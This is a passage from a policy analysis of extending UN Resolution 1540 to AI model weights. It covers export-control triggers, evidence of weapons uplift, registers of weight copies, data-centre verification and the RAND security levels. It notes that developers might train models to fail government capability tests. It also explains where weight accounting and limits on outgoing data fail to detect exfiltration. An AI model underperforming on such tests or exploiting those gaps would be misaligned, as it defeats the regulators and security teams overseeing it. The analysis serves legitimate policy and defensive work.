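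A top-ten place in a ranking can mean little. HK01's *最新AI模型排名出爐 Gemini力壓GPT登頂 DeepSeek跌出三甲* (2026) reports that a ranking published in November by SuperCLUE, a Chinese benchmark, covered only 19 models, so more than half would make the top ten. SuperCLUE treats scores within one point of each other as a tie. Four models shared sixth place among the Chinese entrants with around 42 points, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon ranked first overall with 73.62. Nobody could determine a model's rank by examining its weights file. A model could also drop out of the top ten because a rival released a better one, and a company that wanted to avoid needing a licence could keep its model out of the tests.

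The Commerce Ministry's spokesperson said in published answers on the draft that most of the proposed items had specific technical indicators and that exporters must judge for themselves whether the interim registration applies to them. The ranking trigger makes that judgement very hard. The ministry may want the discretion, or it may name the rankings in the final text.

### What the Chinese draft covers besides weights

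The American entry covered only the numbers that training produces. The bureau reasoned that architectures and supporting code are often public, or much easier to reconstruct than a new set of weights. China's entry also covers important checkpoints (copies saved partway through training), underlying source code, architecture design, and techniques for improving training and speeding up the finished model.

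Including checkpoints makes sense under any test, because one saved near the end of training is almost as useful as the final version. The other additions protect commercial know-how more than they prevent misuse, and they make classification harder. If the same technique for faster training works on a model of 2 trillion parameters and on one a tenth the size, an exporter cannot easily tell whether describing it to a colleague abroad releases the controlled model's technology. An entry limited to weights and late checkpoints would achieve most of Resolution 1540's purpose, since someone who wants help with a weapon needs a working model and has little use for the source code that trained it.

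Two separate Chinese entries cover models based on their training data. Jincheng Tongda & Neal explain that the draft would ban exports of large models trained on China's "core data" and require a licence for those trained on "important data", a broad official category of information whose leak might endanger national security or public safety. The licensing entry exempts a model if important data makes up no more than 0.1% of its training data and it meets further conditions, including that its outputs do not reproduce the data. It also exempts data that is lawfully available to the public.

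The idea could help control models that pose a weapons risk, although China did not design it for that purpose. What a biological model can do depends heavily on which sequences it has learned from. An entry could cover any model, whatever its size, trained on a specified collection of dangerous data, such as unpublished results on what makes a virus more transmissible. The developer would know from its records whether a model was covered but, as with compute, nobody else could confirm it from the weights. A percentage exemption would be a mistake because 0.1% of 30 trillion tokens is 30 billion, far more text than a complete set of weapons protocols would need.

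### How capability thresholds work

Developers of the most capable models already sort them by how much they could help weapon makers. A company describes the harm it is worried about, tests whether each new model could contribute to it, and promises stronger security and safeguards if the model could. The tests usually include questions about laboratory work, attempts by specialists to draw out dangerous assistance, and comparisons of people planning a task with and without the model. Managers then use the results to decide whether the model requires the stronger protections.

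Anthropic has two such thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model meets CB-1 if it could significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use known weapons with catastrophic results. CB-2 covers novel weapons with the potential for much worse damage. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 drew a similar line, but measured help to novices against the tools available in 2021. It had no equivalent threshold for nuclear weapons, which it left in a category for further research, so a government that copied it would cover only part of Resolution 1540's scope.

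These thresholds address the right risk, but they are not precise enough to serve as list entries. "Significantly help" does not specify a measurable amount, so two laboratories could test the same model in good faith and disagree. One laboratory could also reach a different result from the same weights a month later, after finding a better way to prompt the model. A company that wanted to avoid a licence could test less thoroughly and so miss a dangerous ability. The exporter may also lack the knowledge it needs, because much of what a nuclear evaluation should cover is secret.

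Export lists can still use measures of performance. China's draft does so for AI agents, programs that plan and carry out tasks on their own. Jincheng Tongda & Neal report that the criteria include how far an agent can take a task, its accuracy and its success rate. An entry for weapons-capable models could specify a score on a test kept by a government laboratory. Developers might then train their models to fail the test, so the laboratory would have to keep the questions private and change them often.

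### The evidence that models help with weapons

In late 2023, as Punzi noted, OpenAI was still rating its models as low risk for weapons of mass destruction. By contrast, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (2026), which sets out the company's tests of the model, puts it past CB-1 but not CB-2. In its *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published in June, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that this model had not reached CB-2 either.

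The June statement is more relevant to a control on weights, because someone with the file can remove the safeguards. It also shows why a regulator should not simply adopt a developer's threshold. A model that can significantly help a well-resourced group is weapons-capable in any ordinary sense, even if it falls short of CB-2. Anthropic has some commercial reason to play such findings down, but also some reason to emphasise them, since they make its models sound powerful. Developers have also applied safeguards as a precaution when they could not rule out that a model had reached a threshold, so a classification alone may not prove that the model can do what the threshold describes.

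Direct evidence from laboratories is scarcer and less alarming. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices, run between June and August 2025. The tasks together modelled the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. One group could use language models, while the other had only the internet. The main endpoint was completing the core workflow, which 5.2% of the group with models did, against 6.6% of the other group.

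Those percentages correspond to four people out of 77 and five out of 76, too few to support a firm conclusion. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from nine percentage points worse with the models to six points better, so the trial cannot rule out that the models nearly doubled the success rate. The model group did better on four of the five individual tasks. In cell culture, for instance, 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, though the difference was not quite statistically significant. Most likely, the models helped a little with some steps but did not make up for a lack of laboratory practice.

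The trial tested models from mid-2025, which were much less capable than those Anthropic described a year later. It also studied novices, while the statement on Mythos 5 was about groups with resources. The two findings are therefore compatible. The trial does not prove that current models are harmless, nor does a developer's evaluation prove that an amateur could now build a weapon. No one seems to have repeated the trial with 2026 models, and a repeat would be the most useful single piece of evidence for anyone drafting an entry.

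Specialised models help in a different way, by producing designs. In *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022), Urbina and colleagues describe how they took a model their company used to find medicines and reversed its scoring so that it rewarded toxicity. In under six hours it proposed 40,000 molecules that met their criteria, including the nerve agent VX and some compounds it predicted would be more toxic. They did not make any of the molecules, and a chemist would still have had to work out how to make them. But the example shows that a model trained with far fewer than 10^26 operations can still be worth worrying about.

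### Three models under the tests

Three models illustrate the differences. The first is a closed general-purpose model that used 3 × 10^26 operations and has 1.5 trillion parameters. Both numbers are invented, since the leading American companies rarely publish them. The second is Kimi K3, which has nearly 3 trillion parameters according to 观察者网's *从DeepSeek到K3* (2026), and the third is a genome model the size of Evo 2. Both lists exempt published weights, so this comparison assumes that all three models are closed.

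| Test | General model | Kimi K3 | Genome model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 operations | Covered | Missed, at about a fifth of the threshold or less | Missed, at about 2% of it |
| 2 trillion parameters | Missed | Covered | Missed, at 2% of it |
| Global top ten | Very probably covered | Covered | Covered only if a specialist ranking counts |
| Capability | Covered if tests show material help | Covered if tests show material help | Depends on whose abilities the threshold considers |

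The compute test classifies the general model correctly only if the model contains a fair amount of chemical or biological knowledge. The entry would still apply if the developer had spent the same operations on video or had removed dangerous biology from the training data. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al., 2025) compared language models of 6.9 billion parameters trained with and without documents related to biological threats. The filtered models did much worse on questions about the subject and about as well on unrelated tasks. They were also resistant to substantial later training on the missing material. A test based on training compute could hardly distinguish the filtered models from the unfiltered ones.

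Kimi K3 is an example of the opposite error. Its training compute was far below the threshold of the American control, although it competes with models that the control would have covered. The Chinese triggers do cover it, but on grounds that have little to do with weapons. These are its number of parameters and possibly its place on a leaderboard for building web interfaces, where 观察者网 reports that it scored 1,679 points and finished ahead of Claude Fable 5. Deciding whether it belongs on a list made for Resolution 1540 would require testing it without its safeguards.

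The numerical tests fail altogether for the genome model, and a badly worded capability test can fail too. CB-1 covers help to people with a basic technical education. A model that outputs DNA sequences is of little use to them, but it might save an experienced virologist months of work. An entry would also need to cover help to experts, or it would miss the kind of tool that the bureau used as its example.

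Training compute is a fairly good guide to the general capability of general-purpose models, at least among those trained in similar ways at about the same time. A model's relevance to weapons depends more narrowly on what it learned about pathogens, toxic chemicals or nuclear design, and on who would be using it. The best argument for a compute threshold is that it is easy to apply and that a developer knows before training ends whether a model will cross it. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defends the threshold on such grounds as a first filter for picking out models for closer scrutiny, but says it should not determine by itself which safeguards a model needs. ECCN 4E091 used a compute threshold as its whole definition of which weights were controlled.

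### Testing first, then listing by name

A better entry would probably use a compute threshold to decide which models need testing, and the test results to decide which ones are controlled. Developers would have to notify the government of any general model trained with more than a set amount of compute, and of any biological or chemical model above a much lower threshold, with 10^23 operations as a starting point. A government laboratory, or another laboratory the government trusted, would then test the model without its safeguards. If the model gave material help to novices or experts, the government would add it to the list by name.

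Export controllers often list items by name. The Australia Group lists individual viruses, bacteria and toxins, so exporters don't have to work out how dangerous each one is. The June 2026 order also named Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so Anthropic could tell which models it covered without calculating anything. BIS already issues official classifications to exporters on request, and a similar procedure could handle models that fell below the numerical thresholds but worried their developers.

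The entry would also have to cover modified copies, as the diffusion rule did for weights made abroad. It could say that anything trained or compressed from a listed model stays listed until the government clears it, so whoever made the change would have to test it. The entry would also need a rule for the weeks or months between the end of training and the test results. Controlling the weights from the moment the developer has to give notice would cover that period, though it would also control some harmless models for a while.

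A list of named models would help thieves identify which files are worth stealing, a problem that mostly does not arise with lists of microbes. Developers already disclose much of this information in their system cards, so the extra harm is probably small for the best-known models. It would be greater for a little-known specialised model in a university laboratory, and a government might reasonably notify the owner of such a model in private.

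## Accounting for copies and checking the account

The first of Resolution 1540's duties would require a government that put a weapons-capable model on its control list to account for the model's weights. Nuclear operators have accounted for plutonium and uranium for decades by detecting shortages, but that method would not detect the copying of weights, because copying a file leaves the original in place.

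### How nuclear accounting reveals a loss

The International Atomic Energy Agency, or IAEA, inspects civil nuclear sites to check that governments are not diverting material to weapons. Its safeguards glossary sets out the method. An operator divides its site into areas, with a measuring point wherever material enters or leaves. It starts from a measured inventory, adds every receipt, subtracts every shipment and recorded loss, and so works out how much material should be there. Then it measures what is actually there. The difference is the "material unaccounted for":

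material unaccounted for = (opening inventory + increases − decreases) − closing inventory

Suppose a store opens the year with 120 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg and ships 30 kg. It should hold 130 kg, so if the operator can find only 126 kg, 4 kg are unaccounted for. In a store of sealed, numbered containers this difference should be zero, and the IAEA treats any other result as a problem to investigate. A plant that handles powders and solutions rarely gets exactly zero, because measurements are imprecise and some material sticks to the equipment. The glossary gives an expected uncertainty of 1% for plutonium reprocessing, so an error of 8 kg would be unremarkable at a plant that handles 800 kg between inventories.

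Eight kilograms is also the IAEA's "significant quantity" of plutonium, the approximate amount at which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be excluded. For highly enriched uranium, the figure is 25 kg of uranium-235. Inspectors plan their visits so that anyone who diverts this much between two of them has a good chance of being detected. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA’s “Significant Quantity”*, says it is wrong to describe the significant quantity as the least that a bomb requires, as people often do. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium, and Moore estimates that adopting this figure would require about twice as many inspections from the IAEA, which is already short of money.

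The IAEA also considers how soon a thief or a government could use the material. It estimates that turning plutonium metal into weapon components would take seven to ten days, while low-enriched uranium would take between three months and a year. Inspectors therefore need to check the metal more often.

A shortfall can signal theft because anyone who takes a kilogram of plutonium leaves the operator with a kilogram less. To hide the loss, the thief has to fake something, and that can leave evidence. The concealment methods in the glossary include falsifying records, substituting dummy fuel assemblies and borrowing material from another plant while inspectors are on site.

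### Why the balance always closes for a file

A thief can copy a weight file and leave the original in place. The closing inventory will then match the books without false records or dummy files.

An inventory of model weights could be more precise than any inventory of plutonium. A program can compute a file's hash, a short string of characters that changes if even one weight changes. An inspector can recompute the hash to check whether a file is exactly the one in the register, with no measurement error. But the inventory would reveal a theft only if the thief deleted the original, because copying a file leaves it unchanged.

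A surplus would be better evidence. Nuclear accounting also allows for unexplained gains, though at a bulk plant these are often measurement error. If an inspector found an unregistered copy of the weights, something would have gone wrong, even if an engineer had only forgotten to delete a test file. But a thief would probably keep the stolen weights where inspectors never visit, so finding no surplus would prove little.

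For weights, the significant quantity would be a single complete copy. There would also be much less time to detect a theft. A thief with suitable chips could run a stolen model the same day, while an inspector on a half-yearly schedule might arrive five months later. Police who seize a stolen drive can't tell whether the thief copied the weights first, whereas they can weigh seized plutonium and compare the result with the amount missing.

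### Counting chips instead

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes a prominent case for borrowing from nuclear non-proliferation. It argues that even rival powers share an interest in keeping dangerous AI from terrorists, as they do with fissile material. It also argues that uranium gave governments something physical to control, a role that AI chips would fill in its scheme. Governments would monitor chip shipments, track inventories and use features built into the chips to locate them. The paper treats weights separately, under information security, and would protect them much as governments protect other sensitive information.

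Chips suit this kind of accounting because few factories can make the advanced ones, a chip can't be copied like a file, and a stolen chip leaves an empty slot. An inventory of chips would also make it harder to train a large model in secret, because 10^26 operations would occupy 30,000 Nvidia H100s for over three months (see the previous section).

It would do much less to stop someone from running stolen weights. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a model with 2 trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would fit on about 30 of them with some room for working data. That is a thousandth of the number needed for the training run. The diffusion rule was not designed to catch quantities this small. The Bureau of Industry and Security would have let a buyer in most countries receive up to 26.9 million units of processing performance a year without a licence if the buyer signed a certificate.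 That is about 1,700 H100s, enough to run more than 50 copies of the model.

Smugglers already move chips in larger numbers. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a US case against a network that moved at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025, using false shipping papers. At a guess of $30,000 a chip, that is over 5,000 chips.

Critics of the nuclear comparison usually reply that weights are more like encryption code, which spread around the world despite export controls, than like centrifuges. Gomes similarly argues that published models, as digital files, are so easy to copy that one country's restrictions are unlikely to contain them, and that restricting access without offering a supervised alternative pushes users towards infrastructure that nobody monitors. He would put the controls in the chips, overseen by an international body that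 does for AI roughly what the IAEA does for nuclear material. Hendrycks and colleagues largely agree with him about where to put the controls.

The encryption comparison is right about weights that have already leaked or been released, but less convincing for those that haven't. A competent programmer can write a strong encryption program from a published description. Recreating the weights of a leading model means repeating a training run that few companies can afford, so at first only the developer and its chosen hosts have them. Because weights are easy to copy, an account of them would be most useful before the first leak or public release, while there are few holders to watch.

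### What a register of weights could record

A register could limit the number of places from which someone could steal the weights, and help investigators work out who took them. It would need an entry for every authorised version of the model, including checkpoints saved late in training and compressed or retrained versions. Each entry would include the version's hash and the version it was derived from. Without a record of derivation, a government could not enforce the rule suggested in the previous section, that anything derived from a listed model stays listed.

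A developer might retrain a model for hundreds of business customers, so derivatives could quickly outnumber everything else in the register. Developers often store the result as an adapter, a small file of changes that does nothing without the original weights. A sensible register would leave out adapters and record only complete models. A search by hash would miss a stolen copy that had been converted to another format, because conversion changes the file's hash but not what the model can do.

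The register would list, for each file, the device that holds it, the building where the device is kept, and the company responsible. Both sender and receiver would record every transfer. The IAEA already matches shipments against receipts for nuclear material and sends states a statement of the results twice a year. An access log would record which person or program read the file, when, and how much data they took. Someone other than the host's administrators should hold a copy of the log, since an administrator who stole the weights could otherwise delete the evidence.

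Encryption keys may be easier to account for than files. If a developer encrypts the weights, a copied file is useless to anyone without the key. The developer can keep the key in a tamper-resistant device that logs each use, and an inspector can count those devices and read their logs. This wouldn't cover every usable copy, because a machine has to decrypt the weights to run the model, but it would reduce the number of places where one exists.

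The diffusion rule called for many of these records but did not combine them in a register. BIS's guidelines for approved data-centre operators required a "complete facility-specific chip accounting" every 1 February and 1 August, showing how many advanced chips of each type the operator had bought, transferred, installed, lost, damaged, relocated or resold. For the weights of listed models, the guidelines required storage on dedicated devices, usage logs and monitoring of how fast data left each interface. Operators had to keep their records for five years and let BIS audit them, but nobody had to report how many copies of a model existed or where they were.

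The Bureau of Industry and Security also required approved data centres to submit a twice-yearly inventory of "eligible items received". The phrase is not limited to chips, so a lawyer could have argued that it covered a weight file sent from the United States. The inventory would still have omitted any copies the data centre then made, because the data centre would not have received them.

Another clause also relied on physical location. Some applicants had to explain how they would verify that their chips had not left the approved country, for instance by timing the chips' replies to nearby servers. This test works for chips because a reply takes longer to arrive from farther away. It would not detect a file copied to another country, because the copy in the approved country would still pass.

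### One model at three cloud hosts

A hypothetical developer has a listed model of 2 trillion parameters. At its own data centre it keeps the final weights, a compressed version and four late checkpoints, each with a backup, which makes 12 files. Three cloud companies run the model for customers. Each holds the final weights and the compressed version, both with backups, so together they hold another 12 files. The register therefore lists 24 files.

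Each host also loads the weights into the memory of the machines that answer customers' requests. There might be 100 such copies on a busy afternoon and 30 at night. A list of these copies would be out of date within minutes, so the register would list the machines authorised to load the weights, and automatic logs would record the copies themselves.

| What the inspector wants to confirm | Available evidence | What the inspector could still miss |
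|---|---|---|
| The 24 files are where the register puts them | A fresh hash of each file | Nothing about these files |
| Only authorised machines load the weights | Serial numbers and key logs | Machines outside the inspected buildings |
| Each transfer went to the right host | The sender's log matched against the receiver's | Transfers that neither side logged |
| The developer saved only four late checkpoints | Training and storage logs | A checkpoint saved with logging switched off |
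| A host destroyed an old copy | Watching the host wipe or shred the drive | Another copy made earlier |
| No other copies exist | Searches of storage, interviews with staff | Encrypted, disguised or offline copies |

Suppose an engineer at the second host copied the compressed version onto a portable drive in March. In July the inspector finds 24 files, all with correct hashes. The opening inventory was 24, the register shows no increases or decreases, and the closing inventory is 24, so the account shows nothing missing.

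The access log might show the engineer's copying, since copying the file means reading 2 terabytes and a good log would record that. But the host's machines read the same file whenever they restart, so the copying would stand out only if it used an unusual account, time or destination. The inspector would probably learn more from an afternoon reading the logs than from counting the files again.

An honest host could also fail the count. Cloud storage systems automatically keep duplicates of a file on several drives in case one fails, often without showing them to the customer. The rules would have to specify whether these duplicates count as separate copies. If the duplicates counted, the 24 files might become 70 or more, and the total would change whenever a drive failed.

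The register would probably be most useful after a leak. If the compressed version turned up online, investigators could rule out anyone who had held only the checkpoints. The developer could narrow the search further by giving each host a version with tiny, harmless differences in the weights. Gomes lists such fingerprinting, along with registries of where models came from, among the defences against people who extract a model without permission. An engineer who knew that a leaked copy would identify the host might hesitate to sell one. Fingerprinting would deter a foreign government's spy much less, since that government would have no reason to publish the file.

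### Who would check

Under Resolution 1540 the state would do the checking. The IAEA can inspect a nuclear plant because the state has signed an agreement allowing it, and no such agreement exists for weights. A government would have to appoint its own inspectors or rely on private ones. The diffusion rule relied on private inspectors to check security. Approved data centres needed a yearly certificate from an accredited outside assessor, who could in principle also have examined a register of weights.

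If the developer's three hosts in the example were in three different countries, a national inspector would have no right to enter the foreign sites unless the contracts or the host governments allowed it. Each government would also have to decide how much of its register to share, because a full list of where the weights are would be very useful to a thief.

The 1540 Committee, made up of the Security Council's fifteen members, could not fill this gap because it cannot impose sanctions and depends mainly on what states report about themselves. By its comprehensive review in 2022, more than 180 of the UN's 193 members had sent a first report.

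That is a good response rate, but it is little evidence that anyone's accounts are accurate. The committee's matrix records whether a state has a law on a subject, such as accounting for biological materials, and a penalty for breaking it. The committee describes the matrix as an aid to implementation and does not use it to measure compliance. A government that legally required a register of weights could truthfully report that law, and the committee still would not know how many copies existed.

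Implementation of Resolution 1540 has generally been weaker for biological materials than for nuclear and chemical ones. The nuclear and chemical treaties have their own inspectorates, while the Biological Weapons Convention has none. Model weights would also start without an inspectorate, and they would have no convention either.

Up to nine experts compile the committee's matrices and help states that ask for assistance. They can visit a country only if its government invites them. Council members have long disagreed about how much the experts should do on their own initiative, and Russia in particular has resisted giving them a more independent role. The committee works by consensus, so any member can block a change. Auditing registers of weights would go far beyond what the experts do now.

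The committee's current mandate runs to 30 November 2032, and the Council has asked for another comprehensive review before December 2027. That review would be a good time to ask states whether they keep any account of weapons-capable models. A yes or no from the United States and China would be useful even if nobody could verify it.

### Keeping the weights at known sites

Researchers who study how to verify international agreements on AI mostly avoid trying to count copies around the world. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest using strong security to keep weights from leaving a data centre and monitoring the site closely. They propose this as a way to monitor every running copy of a model, but it would also suit a duty to account for weights, because inspectors would only have to watch the exits and what happens inside.

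The first step is to know which data centres exist. Inspectors could visit the declared ones, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none are removed. For undeclared sites, Scher and Thiergart would rather follow chips through the supply chain than search for hidden buildings, because the supply chain is narrow and a secret data centre may be hard to spot. Chips could eventually report their own location, but someone who extracted a chip's secret key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

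Inspectors would also need to know that the model they were shown was the one in use. Some chips already have a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, that can run only code both sides have approved. That code could confirm that the weights under test matched those serving customers, without revealing the weights to the inspector. Scher and Thiergart warn that existing chips may not be secure enough against a well-resourced government, the adversary they assume throughout.

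Their proposal for "compute accounting" comes closest to the nuclear method. A data centre would keep a register of what its chips had done, and inspectors would check whether the unexplained chip-hours were enough for a forbidden training run. Chip-hours, unlike files, can be accounted for like plutonium, because an hour spent on a secret job is not available for a declared one. A data centre with 100,000 chips has about 437 million chip-hours in half a year. If inspectors could confirm how it used 98% of them, fewer than 9 million would remain unexplained, while training a model with 10^26 operations on H100s would take about 70 million.

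The same balance would not reveal a stolen model running on thirty of the building's chips, which would use about 130,000 chip-hours over the half-year, or 0.03% of the total. To detect it, inspectors would need an account several times more precise than the IAEA expects from a uranium enrichment plant, where the expected uncertainty is 0.2%. The thief could also run the model elsewhere.

Some of this could start now. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) rates periodic inspections and continuous monitoring of data centres as highly ready, meaning that they face no technological obstacle. It gives weight security a medium rating because significant work remains, and gives models that run only on particular hardware a low one because nobody has a functional prototype. These are preliminary estimates by three researchers who favour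 building the capacity for a halt, but the order seems plausible. The low rating is unfortunate for anyone designing a register, because tying a model to registered machines would make stolen copies useless, and counting the machines would then be almost as good as counting the copies.

Barnett and colleagues also rate whistleblowing as highly ready, and Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective. Whistleblowing may be the best check available for weights, because the engineer in the example left the inventory intact but colleagues may have noticed the drive. A law that created a register could require staff to report unregistered copies and could protect those who did. This would cost little and require no new technology.

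## Protecting weights against theft

Registers and whistleblowers can reveal that someone has taken a model's weights, but nobody can undo the copying. Most of the benefit of applying Resolution 1540 to weights would therefore have to come from preventing the first theft. The resolution addresses prevention by requiring states to secure related materials (paragraph 3(a)) and physically protect them (paragraph 3(b)).

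Securing plutonium largely means protecting it physically, but many thieves could steal model weights without entering the building. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, lists 38 ways of stealing weights in nine categories, only one of which is unauthorised physical access. A government could satisfy a literal reading of paragraph 3(b) with fences and guards and leave most of the other routes open, so the duty to secure the weights would have to cover those routes.

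### Security levels and the attackers they should stop

The RAND report, by Sella Nevo and colleagues, also introduced the security levels that people in the field now use when discussing weights. The team interviewed 32 specialists, including government security officials and security staff at leading AI companies. It sorted attackers into five classes by their resources and skill, asked the specialists which kinds of theft each class could carry out, and defined one security level (SL) for each class.

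| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who try many targets at random | Login with a second factor, access logs |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centres |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, well-resourced terrorist groups, disgruntled staff, industrial spies | Dedicated devices, a few approved ways to reach the weights, an insider-threat programme |
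| SL4 | Most ordinary operations by leading state services | Hardware limits on outgoing data, four independent layers of security |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone |

Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. RAND says that systems at the first four levels "can likely thwart" the attackers in question, but it is less confident about the top level, saying that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to do so.

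RAND presents its lists of measures as benchmarks, not as a compliance standard. A company could implement nearly every measure on the SL4 list and still have its weights stolen from a forgotten old backup on a less secure server. Extra spending on digital security also does not make up for careless hiring.

### Which level suits Resolution 1540

SL3 is the obvious candidate because it is the lowest level meant to stop terrorist groups, which were the Security Council's main worry in 2004. It also covers employees acting for themselves, who are non-state actors under the resolution's definition. RAND judged that eight of the 38 kinds of theft it listed were probably infeasible for the three weaker classes of attacker but feasible for at least one of the two classes of state operation. Defending against those eight accounts for much of the extra expense at SL4 and SL5.

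The text of the resolution leaves open whether a state must protect weights from foreign intelligence services. Paragraph 3 is not limited to non-state actors, so a strict reader could say that it must. But the measures only have to be "appropriate", and a government could reasonably argue that a company need not be able to defeat the world's best-funded spies.

The measures needed for SL3 will also change. The level is defined by the kind of attacker it must stop, and RAND's measures reflect what the specialists thought such attackers could do in 2024. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) warns that AI now helps attackers to find software vulnerabilities and to launch or scale up attacks. If a criminal group can do in 2027 what only a state service could do in 2024, keeping it out will take some of the measures that RAND placed at SL4. A law that copied the 2024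 list would gradually become outdated, so it would be better to define the kind of attacker in the law and update the measures separately.

### The diffusion rule's conditions for stored weights

The diffusion rule is the most detailed attempt so far to turn weight security into legal conditions, which were in paragraphs 14, 15 and 18 of its guidelines for approved data centres.

Paragraph 14 required a facility to follow NIST 800-53, the US standards institute's catalogue of security controls, at the FedRAMP High level, the US government's baseline for cloud services that handle its most sensitive unclassified data. The Bureau of Industry and Security added nine controls from the same catalogue, including round-the-clock guards, test break-ins at the building and a security operations centre. It also rated weights "high" for confidentiality, integrity and availability. US federal practice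 uses that rating for information whose loss could have severe or catastrophic effects.

An outside assessor had to certify all this each year. The assessor needed FedRAMP accreditation and had to have already certified at least one cloud provider at the High level, which would have kept out firms with no relevant experience. Paragraph 14 also required that the core server areas have no windows and that the operator have either a guard patrol at all hours or an intrusion alarm with a response within 15 minutes.

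Paragraph 15, which dealt specifically with AI, required operators to follow the US National Security Agency's guidance on deploying AI systems securely. They had to keep listed weights on devices that no other organisation used, so that a weakness in another organisation's software could not expose them. They also had to limit how fast data could leave.

Paragraph 18 required the operator to have a vetting plan for everyone with access to the data centre or its systems, and a programme for detecting and managing insider threats. Before letting anyone in without an escort, the operator had to check them against US sanctions lists. It also had to exclude people who had worked for the government, armed forces or intelligence services of Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. People who had worked for companies based in those places needed further checks.

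These checks suit a rule about rivalry between states better than one about terrorism. US sanctions lists do include known terrorists, but a terrorist sympathiser with a clean record who had worked only in, say, Norway would pass every named check. Only the insider-threat programme might detect such a person. A version written for Resolution 1540 would need more checks on an applicant's conduct and associates, and could probably have fewer on former employers.

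The conditions fall somewhere around SL3 on RAND's scale, with a few elements from SL4. RAND lists dedicated devices and an insider-threat programme under SL3, and FedRAMP High under SL4. But the conditions do not cap the number of people with access to the weights or require chips that keep the weights encrypted during use. They also do not require hardware to enforce the limit on outgoing data, so an operator could have used software that an intruder might switch off.

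BIS gave companies 365 days from publication to meet the three paragraphs, compared with 120 days for the rest of the rule. It gave up enforcing the rule eight months before the 365-day deadline, so no facility ever had to meet those requirements.

### The six-month test

The limit on outgoing data relies on the size of the weights. The operator had to review every interface that gave direct or indirect access to the weights and work out how fast each one needed to send data for its legitimate purpose. The operator then had to monitor the outgoing data and cap it at that rate. If the weights could leave within six months at the permitted rate, the interface had to be narrow, with a well-defined function such as answering users' requests, and the operator had to secure it against extraction of the model.

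A model with 2 trillion parameters takes up 2 terabytes at one byte each, and half a year has about 15.8 million seconds:

2,000,000,000,000 bytes ÷ 15,768,000 seconds ≈ 127,000 bytes per second

So the test covers any interface that can send at least 127 kilobytes a second. This is slow, since a home broadband connection can often send ten times as much.

It is a lot of text, though. A token of English text is about four characters, or four bytes. Someone receiving a reply at 50 tokens a second gets about 200 bytes a second, so the threshold corresponds to roughly 630 people receiving replies at once. If a typical reply has 500 tokens, that is about 5.5 million replies a day. The true numbers would be lower, because each fragment of text is sent with addresses and formatting that may take more room than the text.

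Any popular commercial service would exceed this. OpenAI told the news site Axios in July 2025 that ChatGPT users were sending 2.5 billion prompts a day. At 500 tokens a reply, that is 5 terabytes of text a day, which would match the size of the 2-terabyte file in about ten hours. The comparison is loose because several models and many data centres share that traffic, but the margin is so wide that this hardly matters.

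The rule would have let such services continue, because a programming interface that takes in questions and sends back answers is the kind of narrow interface it allowed. The test would have had more effect on the tools that staff use. An internal link running at a gigabyte a second can move the 2 terabytes in 33 minutes, and research or backup software often lets people read files directly. An operator would have had to replace that general access with a purpose-built tool, such as a program that can only load the weights into approved machines.

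The drafting left a large ambiguity over whether "interface" means one customer's account or the whole service. If each account counts separately, nearly all of them pass, since an account receiving 200 bytes a second would need more than 300 years to collect 2 terabytes. Nearly all commercial services fail if the whole service is one interface. The second reading fits the purpose better, because a thief inside the system would not have to stay within one customer's allowance.

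The test also protects small models much less than large ones. A genome model with 40 billion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 80 gigabytes. To keep that file from leaking out within six months, an interface would have to hold its output below about 5 kilobytes a second, a rate that can serve only 25 people reading text. At 127 kilobytes a second, the file would be out in about a week. RAND says its analysis assumes models of several terabytes, whose size makes theft easier to monitor or prevent. Some of the models that matter most for biological weapons may be smaller than that.

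RAND's specialists argued heatedly about limits on outgoing data. Some thought them extremely useful and compatible with normal business, while others thought them ineffective and impossible to apply without severe harm to legitimate use. Both sides may be right, depending on the interface. A low limit seems workable for text. Scher and Thiergart describe a group of 128 chips with fast connections to each other but a very slow connection to the outside, which is enough for text but too slow for the group to join a large training run. They propose this to verify limits on training, but the slow connection would also keep weights from being copied out.

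If such a group served 500 readers at once, it would send about 100 kilobytes a second, and 2 terabytes would take 231 days. Ten groups in one building, each within its own limit, could together send it in 23 days, so an operator has to cap the total for the building as well as each group. Images and video would also be a problem, because a service that produced a one-megabyte picture every eight seconds would already be at the six-month threshold.

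### What developers have in place

Companies say little about their security, partly for good reasons. *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights published by the research organisation FAR.AI, offers an outside estimate that most leading laboratories are finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, and that the most advanced may have begun on SL4. The speaker describes the estimate as personal and notes that nothing public confirms it.

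If it is right, the typical developer of a weapons-capable model does not yet meet the lowest security level intended to stop a well-resourced terrorist group. Anthropic places its Claude Opus 5.5 past the company's first threshold for chemical and biological weapons, so the problem already affects models on sale.

The companies' published commitments vary in scope. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) described more than 100 security controls aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state actors, including preliminary limits on the flow of data out of the places where the weights are stored. These controls are close to what Resolution 1540 would require if applied to weights. But the company's policy at the time excluded sophisticated insiders, a group that RAND's SL3 is supposed to protect against.

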